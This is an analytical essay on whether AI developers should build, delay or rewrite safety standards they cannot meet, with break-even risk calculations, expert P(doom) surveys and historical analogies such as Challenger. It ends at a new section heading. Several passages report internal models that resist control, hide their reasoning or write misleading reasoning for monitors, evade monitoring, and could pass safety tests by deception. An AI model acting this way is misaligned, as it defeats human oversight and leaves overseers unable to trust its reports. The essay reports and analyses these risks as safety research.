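# Whether to build AI or rewrite the safety standard when it is unclear which premise is wrong

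## What is being decided when an AI safety standard cannot be met?

Companies that develop the most capable AI systems set themselves safety standards. A standard is what a developer must show about a system before building or releasing it, for example that it will not help an amateur make a biological weapon, or that it will stay under the control of the people who run it. Each standard is based on a bar, which is the highest probability of catastrophe that the developer or society is willing to accept. Catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. By meeting the standard, a developer checks that the risk is below the bar. If a developer wants a system but cannot meet the standard for it and does not expect to soon, someone has to decide whether to leave the system unbuilt, build it anyway, or conclude that the standard was too strict.

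Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, are close to that position. Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm*, a November Axios story based on more than two dozen sources, that many of their employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. According to the story, those models have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and researchers have not found a technical solution. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others say the companies should stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may hold back even if doing so hurts the company. This anonymous testimony is poor evidence of how dangerous the models are, but better evidence that people who know them well disagree about what to do with them.

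The disagreement also covers models that are never released. One idea under debate is to reserve future models for use inside the companies, but an Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic already has at least one internal model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a system that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and generating data, though the company had no plans to offer it to outsiders. If a model can escape human control, it can do so from its developer's own computers. Building therefore has to include training a system and using it internally, while release is a separate decision.

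Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. Some researchers want the kind of assurance that security engineers want for systems under attack. Those engineers assume that someone will find any flaw that exists, so they ask for an argument that there is none. A bridge that has passed its load tests is probably sound, because wind and traffic don't seek out its weakest joint. A sufficiently capable AI may be more like an attacker, because it could search for flaws itself. If models become smarter than people, one researcher told Mills, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Good behaviour in a test means little if the system can recognise the test. There are early signs of the problem. Mills's sources described internal models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for human monitors,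 and Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performs better than earlier models and is also better at avoiding monitoring.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which in aviation or nuclear power is a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about a system's risk. OpenAI called this an aspiration and conceded that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI, since each new level of capability brings new complexity. A developer that made an aviation-grade safety case a binding requirement today would probably be unable to comply.

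### The argument against building

Getting from an unmet standard to the conclusion that nobody should build takes four steps.

1. No developer can meet the standard for the system in question.
2. Building the system without meeting the standard carries a probability of catastrophe above the bar.
3. Nobody should build a system whose probability of catastrophe is above the bar.
4. Restraint is feasible.
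5. Therefore nobody should build the system.

Step 1 is the supposition that sets the problem. Steps 2, 3 and 4 are the premises that a critic can attack.

Step 2 rests on someone's estimate of how likely a catastrophe is if a system that does not meet the standard is built. That estimate needs its own support, because a system may be harmless even if its developer cannot prove that it is safe.

Step 3 depends on the bar, which needs a unit as well as a number. The online essay *Is AI Alignment Enough?* borrows a very lax bar from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. For each "pivotal" engineering task an AI performs, meaning one of superhuman difficulty and world-changing effect, the chance that the AI kills a billion people or more must be less than 50 percent. Because this bar applies to each task, the risk accumulates. At 49 percent a task, the chance that at least one of two tasks ends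 in disaster is 1 − 0.51², or 74 percent. For AI systems that run continuously, the essay sets a second bar of 1 percent a year, and it calls these figures arbitrary. The exact bar doesn't matter if the estimated risk is high enough. Even with bars this loose, the essay concludes that humanity should not switch on a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, until someone can prove it aligned.

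Restraint, in step 4, means not building, whether one developer refrains alone or all refrain together. Any company can stop its own training runs, but if its rivals carry on, the catastrophe may come from one of their systems. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who see a race they cannot safely slow on their own, and who want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. One Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned rather than contribute to that race. Coxon was able to refrain alone, but it is disputed whether all developers can refrain together. The argument depends on their being able to, because steps 1 to 3 show that building is too dangerous but not that refusing to build would make anyone safer.

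In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, makes a similar division. He distinguishes safety progress (the ability to develop new capabilities safely), risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast the danger) and capability restraint (the ability to hold development back when safety requires it). These correspond to steps 1, 2 and 4. None corresponds to step 3, because the bar is a value judgement that better engineering will not supply, while Carlsmith's three factors are abilities that a civilisation can improve with effort.

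### Forward to the conclusion, or back from it

People who find the premises credible accept the conclusion that follows from them. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, does this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), a response to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lifland does not think that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He concludes that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal.

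Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour near the Grand Canyon, in fog too thick to see the edge. Amodei proposes pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Häggström had earlier likened this to slowing to 50, but now calls that too generous and puts the figure at 85, because Anthropic has offered to wait only 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. He thinks the driver should stop. The analogy is unfair to pacing in one respect, since driving more slowly does not thin the fog, whereas extra time in AI development might let researchers learn to meet the standard. If they do not learn it, Häggström's point stands, because building a system slowly does not by itself bring its risk within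 the standard's limit.

Amodei (2026) reasons the other way in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. These reasons bear on different parts of the argument. The worry about authoritarian states is a doubt about restraint. The benefits are a reason to tolerate more risk, so they bear on the bar. Believing that AI can be built safely means denying step 1 or step 2, depending on whether "safely" means up to the standard or merely below the bar.

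Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it changed its mind about whether AI can be built safely. A company that would stop on receiving certain evidence is able to stop, so the restraint Amodei considers infeasible must be restraint by all developers together. The remark also makes the case for building depend mostly on the belief that safe building is possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this belief without much argument. The complaint is largely fair. Amodei does argue that AI is not a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the danger depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models. That is a good reason to think that the risk varies with people's choices, but it doesn't show that any choice now available brings the risk below the bar.

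Reasoning backwards is logically valid. If the premises entail the conclusion, a person who is sure that the conclusion is false has to give up at least one premise. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and nobody can consistently have more credence in a set of premises than in a conclusion that follows from them. If a developer grants step 1 and is 90 percent sure that building would be right, its credence that steps 2, 3 and 4 are all true can be no higher than 10 percent. If it regards the three as independent and equally credible, each gets at most 46 percent, the cube root of 0.10. It could instead accept two of them completely and give the remaining one 10 percent. A developer who is confident in building must therefore seriously doubt at least one of the risk, the bar or the feasibility of restraint, and if it cannot say which, it has grounds for being less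 confident.

The source of the confidence also matters. Employees at the AI companies told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety. If a company's revenue is what convinces its executives that building must go on, their conviction is not evidence against any of the premises, however firmly they hold it.

### Four things a developer can do

The first option is to keep the standard and never build the AI. Few people advocate this outright, but some accept it as a possible outcome. *Is AI Alignment Enough?*, for example, allows that the required proof may never arrive. OpenAI has made a similar conditional promise. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Calls for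 Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the same statement said they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control of its own future. The two remarks are compatible as long as OpenAI believes it can build superintelligence and keep control. The promise would require OpenAI to give something up only if the company conceded that it could not.

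A developer can also delay building and use the time to find out whether the standard is reachable or which premise is false. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a version that one company could carry out alone. The company announces that it has stopped its capabilities research, defines the pause in whatever terms suit its own teams, and moves the affected staff to alignment and products. If other developers do not follow, it resumes training. Irving concedes that this is difficult because the company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

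Shorter delays have already happened. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Lifland's group estimates that a delay like this, while other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. Six weeks may be useful to alignment researchers, but it barely slows progress toward dangerous capabilities.

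Waiting to build AI differs from never building it only if the halt eventually ends. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a stop is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology if it is as good as its advocates believe. A pseudonymous contributor to the online forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026), takes nearly the opposite view in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*. wolajacy argues that AI progress in the short run depends on investment, which depends on momentum, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a slump in which the field advances only as chips slowly improve. This argument seems to support a long delay rather than a permanent end, because each later attempt would cost less than the last if chips kept improving.

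The third act is to build in open breach, where the developer leaves the standard as it is, admits that the system does not meet it, and builds anyway. This keeps the record accurate, since nobody can later mistake the system for one that passed, but a rule that its owner has broken once is easier to break again. OpenAI's treatment of safety cases is close to this. The company describes the assurance it would ideally have and continues building while it works towards it. However, OpenAI calls the safety case an aspiration and has not made it a rule, so strictly there is nothing to breach.

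Lastly, a developer can replace the standard it cannot meet with one that it can, and build to that. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. It also said that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. About two weeks later it released GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic has also changed its safety policy. A developer may revise a standard because it has learned something or because it wants to ship a product, and the sequence of delay, revision and release can look the same from outside in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to ask which premise of the argument the developer now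 believes is false, and on what evidence.

### What each failed premise would justify

A mistaken premise supports building only if the risk estimate is too high or the safety bar is too strict. If the estimate is too low or the bar is too lax, correcting the error leaves the case against building at least as strong as before.

The first possibility is that the risk estimate is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bar is 1 percent and the estimate for a system that does not meet the standard is 10 percent, but better evidence shows that the true figure is half a percent. The standard was then excluding a system that satisfies the bar, so the technical requirement was too strict and ought to change, while the bar stays at 1 percent. This is the clearest case for a rewrite, but a limited one, because the new requirement still has to exclude systems that do carry a 10 percent risk.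 Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small" is a claim of this type. How much evidence a developer needs before acting on such a claim depends on the break-even risk, which is the probability of catastrophe at which building and not building have equal expected value.

Someone who thinks the 10 percent estimate is correct and the bar is wrong believes the danger is worth accepting. wolajacy, for example, holds that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. Amodei (2026) describes benefits that might support a higher bar, though without proposing one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions a father who died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it. If the bar is wrong, the honest course is to name a new figure, defend it, and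 derive a new standard from it. A developer who privately holds this view but changes only the technical requirement presents a value judgement as an engineering result. This hides the judgement from the people who would bear the risk, who might have rejected it even if they accepted the engineering.

Infeasible restraint differs from both of these cases because the risk estimate and the safety bar are both right. The worry, in the words of Amodei's earlier essay, is that not building "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". To limit the harm, Lifland proposes that if, and only if, negotiations fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race whatever happens, American developers should resume as slowly as they can without losing to China, and look for ways to slow China down in the meantime. None of this is a reason to rewrite the standard, because a developer that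 built out of fear of its rivals and then described the system as compliant would be making a false claim. If infeasible restraint supports building at all, it supports doing so only while openly acknowledging that the system fails the standard.

The premises may also all be true. In that case the argument is sound, and the right choice is not to build, either permanently or until someone can meet the standard. People who reason backwards from the need to build tend to overlook this possibility because they ruled it out before examining the premises.

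More than one premise can fail at once, as would happen if all three of Amodei's grounds were good. If the true risk is below the bar, or the bar ought to be higher than the risk, then whether this system is acceptable doesn't depend on whether others can be persuaded to hold back. Infeasible restraint is decisive only when the other two premises are true.

### Why "some premise probably fails" is not enough

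Suppose a developer gives each of the three premises a credence of 75 percent and treats them as independent. The probability that all three hold is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42 percent. The developer finds every premise likely but must still have a credence of 58 percent that at least one is false. That 58 percent covers several different situations, so it does not by itself justify building.

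| Which premises fail | Probability | What that would justify |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | Not building |
| Only the risk estimate | 14% | A new technical requirement under the same bar |
| Only the bar | 14% | A new bar, and a standard derived from it |
| Only the feasibility of restraint | 14% | Limiting harm, with standard and bar unchanged |
| Two or all three | 16% | Depends on the combination |

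The most likely single case is that the risk estimate, the bar and restraint all hold. This is three times as probable as the case in which a particular one of them fails and the other two hold. An engineer who thinks that one of three alarms is probably false, but does not yet know which to ignore, is in a similar position.

The risk is acceptable if either the estimate or the bar is wrong, which has a probability of 1 − 0.75², or 44 percent. Rewriting the standard is then the right response. Not building is right if the risk is unacceptable and developers could have avoided it, which has a probability of 42 percent. In the remaining 14 percent, the risk is unacceptable and restraint is infeasible. Rewriting and not building are therefore almost equally likely to be right. Raising the credence in either of the first two premises by a few points would make not building the more likely of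 the two, while lowering it would widen the gap in favor of rewriting.

The figure of 42 percent also depends heavily on the assumption that the premises are independent. Each premise has a 25 percent chance of failing. The argument holds with a probability of 25 percent if the failures never coincide, because their chances then add up to 75 percent, and with a probability of 75 percent if they always coincide. Nobody knows where in that range the true probability lies, and there are considerations on both sides. A high risk estimate may make restraint easier to achieve, because people who believe it have a motive to cooperate. Axios quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". But rivals will be reluctant to give up a technology powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

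The case for rewriting a standard and building to it has the same weakness. It depends on the premises that the developer has correctly identified the failed premise, that the new standard keeps the risk below the bar, and that the developer will abide by it under commercial pressure. If each premise gets a credence of 75 percent, multiplying them also gives 42 percent. Multiplying credences lowers confidence in whichever argument it is applied to, so a critic who applies it to only one side has shown very little.

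The probabilities don't measure how bad each mistake would be. A developer that wrongly refrains from building AI gives up benefits. It may be able to recover some of them later, but not others, such as the lives of people who die in the meantime. A developer that wrongly builds risks extinction or a permanent loss of control. Because the probabilities are so close, at 44 and 42 percent, the decision depends almost entirely on how those two losses compare.

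## How sure must one be that the risk estimate is wrong before building?

A developer that thinks the risk estimate is too high must still decide how sure it needs to be before building. That depends on how large the benefit of building would be if the developer is right and how large the harm would be if it is wrong.

Call the benefit of building B if no catastrophe follows and the loss L if one does, with both measured against not building. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected value of building is (1 − p)B − pL. Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the break-even risk:

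p = B / (B + L)

Building has the higher expected value only when the risk is below the break-even level. With a benefit of 1 and a loss of 99, the break-even risk is 1/100, or 1 percent. Only the ratio of loss to benefit matters, so a loss nine times the benefit would give 10 percent, and a loss 999 times the benefit would give 0.1 percent. People disagree widely about how large the loss is, but the same reasoning applies to any ratio.

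### Why 90 percent confidence is not enough

Suppose the risk of building a certain system is 20 percent if the estimate is right and 0.1 percent if it is wrong. If c is the developer's credence in the low figure, the probability of catastrophe that it should act on is the average of the two, weighted by credence:

0.001c + 0.2(1 − c)

The risk falls below the break-even level of 1 percent only if the developer is more than about 95.5 percent sure that the estimate is wrong (c > 0.19/0.199). A developer that is 90 percent sure still faces a risk of 2.1 percent, about twice the break-even level. A developer that is 75 percent confident in each premise of the argument against building gives the low figure a credence of only 25 percent, so it faces a risk of 15 percent.

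The high figure dominates the average because it is two hundred times the low one. At a credence of 95.5 percent in the optimistic case, that case contributes about 0.1 percentage points of risk and the pessimistic case about 0.9, so nine tenths of the risk comes from a possibility the developer thinks very unlikely. Showing that the optimistic case is even safer would hardly help, because even if the low figure were zero, the developer would still need a credence of 95 percent. Lowering the high figure would help much more. If it were 5 percent instead of 20, a credence of 82 percent would be enough. A developer that wants to build should therefore focus on finding out how large the risk is in the pessimistic case.

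NASA had a similar disagreement before it lost the space shuttle *Challenger* and its crew of seven in 1986. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) recounts that NASA's managers told the official inquiry they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about one in 100. Someone with 90 percent credence in the managers' figure and 10 percent in the engineers' should have expected a loss about once in 1,000 launches, a hundred times the managers' rate. The engineers were closer to the truth, since NASA lost two shuttles in the programme's 135 missions.

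### Mistakes in the argument itself

A developer might try to reach 95.5 percent by commissioning a careful analysis that puts the risk at 0.1 percent. But such an analysis gives the risk on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out what the reader of a risk report should conclude instead:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

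Here X is the catastrophe and A is the proposition that the argument is sound. P(X | A) is the reported risk, and P(X | ¬A) is the risk if the argument has a serious flaw. In the paper's example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is. That reader should put the risk at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

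The 95.5 percent figure comes from the same formula with different numbers. Here A means that the argument for a 0.1 percent risk is sound, and 20 percent is the risk if it isn't. So the developer needs the chance of a serious mistake in that argument to be below 4.5 percent.

That requirement may not be demanding in the physical sciences. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all papers got the scrutiny that those in top journals get, though many flawed papers never warrant retraction. One of their examples is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. An influential analysis put the chance that it would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter below two in a billion for each year of operation. The analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step has one chance in 10,000 of containing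 a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 0.3 percent, more than a million times the reported risk. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers found a gap in the argument, but their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower.

At Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, the flaw did hide danger. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the reactions of one isotope, lithium-7. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and irradiated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of the crew. The designers made this error even though they understood the underlying theory and knew how much was at stake.

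Very small risk estimates deserve the most suspicion. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. That figure may follow correctly from the physics, but no human argument is that reliable, so the risk a reader should believe in depends almost wholly on the chance that the physics is wrong.

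An argument for a high risk estimate can also be flawed, and allowing for that lowers the estimate. Suppose someone argues that the risk is 99 percent, and a reader thinks the argument is as likely as not to be sound and would otherwise put the risk at 2 percent. The reader should settle on about 50 percent. Doubt about arguments therefore moves both very high and very low estimates towards the middle. This helps the case for building less than the case against it, because a break-even risk of 1 percent is so low. Even a reader whose fallback estimate was 0.1 percent could favour building only if they thought the argument for 99 percent had less than a 1 percent chance of being sound.

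Ord and colleagues recommend adding arguments that do not share each other's weaknesses. If the 0.1 percent figure rests on one argument with a 10 percent chance of being flawed, the risk is 2.1 percent, which is too high. With two independent arguments of the same quality, the chance that both are flawed is 1 percent, and the risk drops to 0.3 percent. A developer can therefore reach the required confidence with individually ordinary arguments, if they really are independent.

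Different pieces of evidence that an AI is safe are often not independent. If a model can recognise when people are testing it, its good behaviour in the test, its innocent-looking written reasoning and its reassuring answers about its goals may all mislead in the same way. Ten such results may be little stronger evidence than one. Evidence from the model's internal workings, or physical limits on what it can reach, would be closer to independent.

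### How the cost of error sets the evidence required

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that how strong the evidence for a hypothesis must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. No evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. People should demand high confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but they can accept with much less confidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

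Rudner also asked what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question. The same question applies to an AI developer that believes the risk estimate is wrong. It should be able to say how much confidence it required and why it did not require more.

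A developer either trains the system or does not, and training it amounts to accepting, for practical purposes, that the risk is low enough. The developer therefore cannot use some philosophers' objection that a scientist need only report how probable a hypothesis is and can leave it to others to accept or reject it. Rudner gave a different reply to this objection, that reporting a probability of p already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p. His reply is not fully convincing, since a person can hold a degree of belief without first accepting a statement about it.

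The objection does point to a mistake that is easy to make in practice, which is counting the harm from an error twice. The break-even risk already includes that harm, through L. Suppose a safety team believes the risk is 5 percent but reports 20 percent because underestimates are so dangerous. If the company's board then applies a 1 percent threshold for the same reason, the company has counted the harm twice. Estimates should be as accurate as possible, and the caution should go into the threshold.

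To get from 25 percent credence in the low estimate of risk to 95.5 percent, a developer's odds must rise from 1:3 to about 21:1. Its evidence must therefore be about 63 times more likely to appear if the risk is low than if it is high. Suppose the evidence is a clean safety test, which a safe system would always pass and a dangerous system would pass half the time by deception. A pass is then only twice as likely if the system is safe, so the developer would need six independent passes.

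Price draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas to show that other institutions already guard more against one kind of error than the other. Emergency rooms admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing one is so much worse. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because they regard convicting an innocent person as the graver error. Price argues that the burden in the AI debate likewise falls on those who would set the danger aside, even when they are experts in the field.

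### How far apart the estimates are

Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, often called P(doom), are even further apart than 0.1 and 20 percent. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the extremes among well-known researchers are Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero.

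Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the largest body of expert opinion in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In autumn 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. Across four versions of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

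These answers are not very stable. Another randomly chosen group of respondents estimated the probability of the same outcome resulting specifically from human inability to control advanced AI. That cannot be more probable than the outcome resulting from AI advances in general, because it is one of the ways AI advances could cause it. Yet the median estimate was 10 percent, twice the median for the broader question. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people had first seen the odds of other improbable events.

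The median estimates of extinction risk also stayed at 5 and 10 percent between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. If respondents had based their extinction figures on a model of how AI will develop, such a large shift would probably have changed them. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI but have no special skill at forecasting. Only 15 percent of the researchers they contacted took part.

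Newer evidence mostly shows that estimates depend heavily on who answers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience of a Harvard University event about AI and extinction answered a slightly modified version of the 5 percent question. Their mean answer before the event began was 50.5 percent, but people who attend such an event are not a representative sample. Selection may affect the researchers' answers too, since those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give Grace and colleagues higher figures. Studying the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, which fits both explanations.

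Researchers seem to have grown more worried since 2023. In a survey that year by Grace and colleagues, 35 percent said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 percent said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain.

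Experts usually offer a personal judgement of the risk. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10 percent. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support such a number and that its precision makes a wild claim seem authoritative. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, likewise treats such estimates as numbers people make up when the question is too tangled to answer. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, map the routes to catastrophe in detail but decline to put a probability on any of them.

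The criticism is fair, but it does not help a developer that wants to build, because an unreliable estimate of 10 percent does not show that the risk is 0.1 percent. To build, the developer needs high confidence that the risk is low, and if nobody has the data to support the 10 percent estimate, nobody can justify that confidence either. Price similarly observes that people who cannot avoid a choice have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities.

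Other estimates come from arguments. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that human extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence using anything like present methods. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne identify four ways humanity might survive. The science may prove too hard (a technical plateau), humanity may ban the research (a cultural plateau), powerful AI may have goals that lead it to spare people (alignment), or people may reliably detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight). Humanity perishes only if all four fail, so the probability of doom is the product of the four chances of failure, each estimated assuming the previous ones have failed.

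The risk estimate depends heavily on the inputs. If each layer has a 50 percent chance of working, the estimate is 6.25 percent. At 90 percent it falls to one in 10,000, and at 10 percent it rises to about 66 percent. Cappelen and colleagues consider the most optimistic inputs unreasonable and conclude that the risk is at least 5 percent.

Even these figures are too low for a developer deciding whether to build, because they include the possibility that nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI. Once somebody has built it, both plateaus have failed by definition, and only alignment and oversight remain. The right-hand column below shows the chance that both of those fail, calculated by multiplying Cappelen and colleagues' inputs for each.

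| Chance that each layer works (technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment, oversight) | Doom overall | Doom once extremely powerful AI exists |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
| 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% | 30% |
| 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% | 72% |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% | 81% |

Even the extreme optimist, whose overall figure is one in 10,000, gets a risk of exactly 1 percent, which is the break-even point. The column overstates the danger of any single project, because Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of several thousand years and a developer's next model may be far from extremely powerful. But they do not count a future in which AI governs humanity and leaves people free in their personal lives, which would be a permanent loss of human control.

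Dung, a philosopher who wrote a commentary on Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's paper, argues that their method tends to overestimate the risk because it misses any route to survival that nobody has thought of. For example, many rival AI systems might hold one another in check. Arguments that describe particular disasters tend to underestimate the risk, because they miss disasters that nobody has thought of. Dung proposes using survival stories for an upper bound on the risk and disaster stories for a lower bound. If the lower bound came out above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept in principle that their figure is an upper bound, but doubt that they have missed much.

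In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc disputes the reasons for expecting alignment to fail. Svarc argues that the example of nation states suggests conflict between powerful and weaker parties does not usually end in destruction. Svarc also argues that a system that seeks some power as a means to its ends need not seek it regardless of the consequences, just as a parent needs resources to care for a child without wanting to take over the world. Cappelen and colleagues reply that states are at peace partly because they can hurt one another, whereas people may have no way to deter a vastly more capable AI. They add that they never claimed alignment was very unlikely to succeed, only that it deserves less confidence than extreme optimists place in it.

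Svarc makes the stronger argument on whether the case for destruction is complete, since Cappelen and colleagues do not give a mechanism that leads from conflict to extinction. But refuting an argument for a high risk does not show that the risk is low. The risk if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues write as P(X | ¬A), has to be very small before building looks acceptable. If it is 5 percent, the median among Grace's respondents, it is still well above the developer's break-even level.

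### Could an invented disaster block any technology?

If a 5 percent credence in a frightening claim can outweigh 95 percent confidence that it is false, it may seem that anyone could stop any technology by making up a disaster. When engineers advised against launching *Challenger* in freezing weather, a shuttle manager, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether they wanted to wait until April. Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, in which a person makes even a tiny probability of catastrophe seem decisive by describing a large enough one.

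If the break-even risk is 1 percent, invented disasters are not enough to block a technology. Suppose somebody claims that a new vaccine has a 20 percent chance of ending humanity. The claim blocks the vaccine only if the listener thinks it has at least about a 1 in 20 chance of being correct, and a claim with no mechanism or evidence behind it deserves a far lower probability. Ord and colleagues consider someone who worries that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Since there is no plausible way for that to happen, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out.

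The fear of AI is different because there are detailed accounts of how a catastrophe could happen, and many of the people who build the technology find them credible. Price concludes that Pascal's mugging is irrelevant here because the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". On this view, a developer may ignore a tiny probability that nothing supports, but has to take a substantial one seriously even when other experts dispute it.

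The size of a stated probability does not show how well supported it is, since someone can say 10 percent as easily as one in a million. The college graduates' answers varied almost a millionfold depending on how they were asked, enough to put AI among either the substantial risks or the negligible ones. Price's defence therefore has to rest on the mechanism and on expert judgement, but the relevant experts disagree and have no track record of forecasting events of this kind.

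The defence also weakens as the limit on acceptable risk gets stricter. Price suggests a comparison with commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and treats that rate as a crude upper limit for a technology that could end the species. The 0.1 percent figure is 10,000 times that limit, so no degree of confidence in it would permit building. A developer would also have to worry again about speculative dangers with tiny probabilities from almost any powerful technology. The developer could dismiss those dangers as too unlikely only by accepting a higher limit.

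Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that even if everyone agrees on the bar, a series of models may add a great deal of risk although each model adds only a little. If each of 100 models carries a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe, every one passes a 1 percent bar, yet the chance of at least one catastrophe is 39 percent. Judging the models one at a time therefore favours building them all, even when the risk of the whole series favours stopping. A developer could apply the bar to its entire development programme, but somebody would have to decide, on grounds other than the risk estimate, where that programme begins and ends.

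## What if the acceptable level of risk is itself in doubt?

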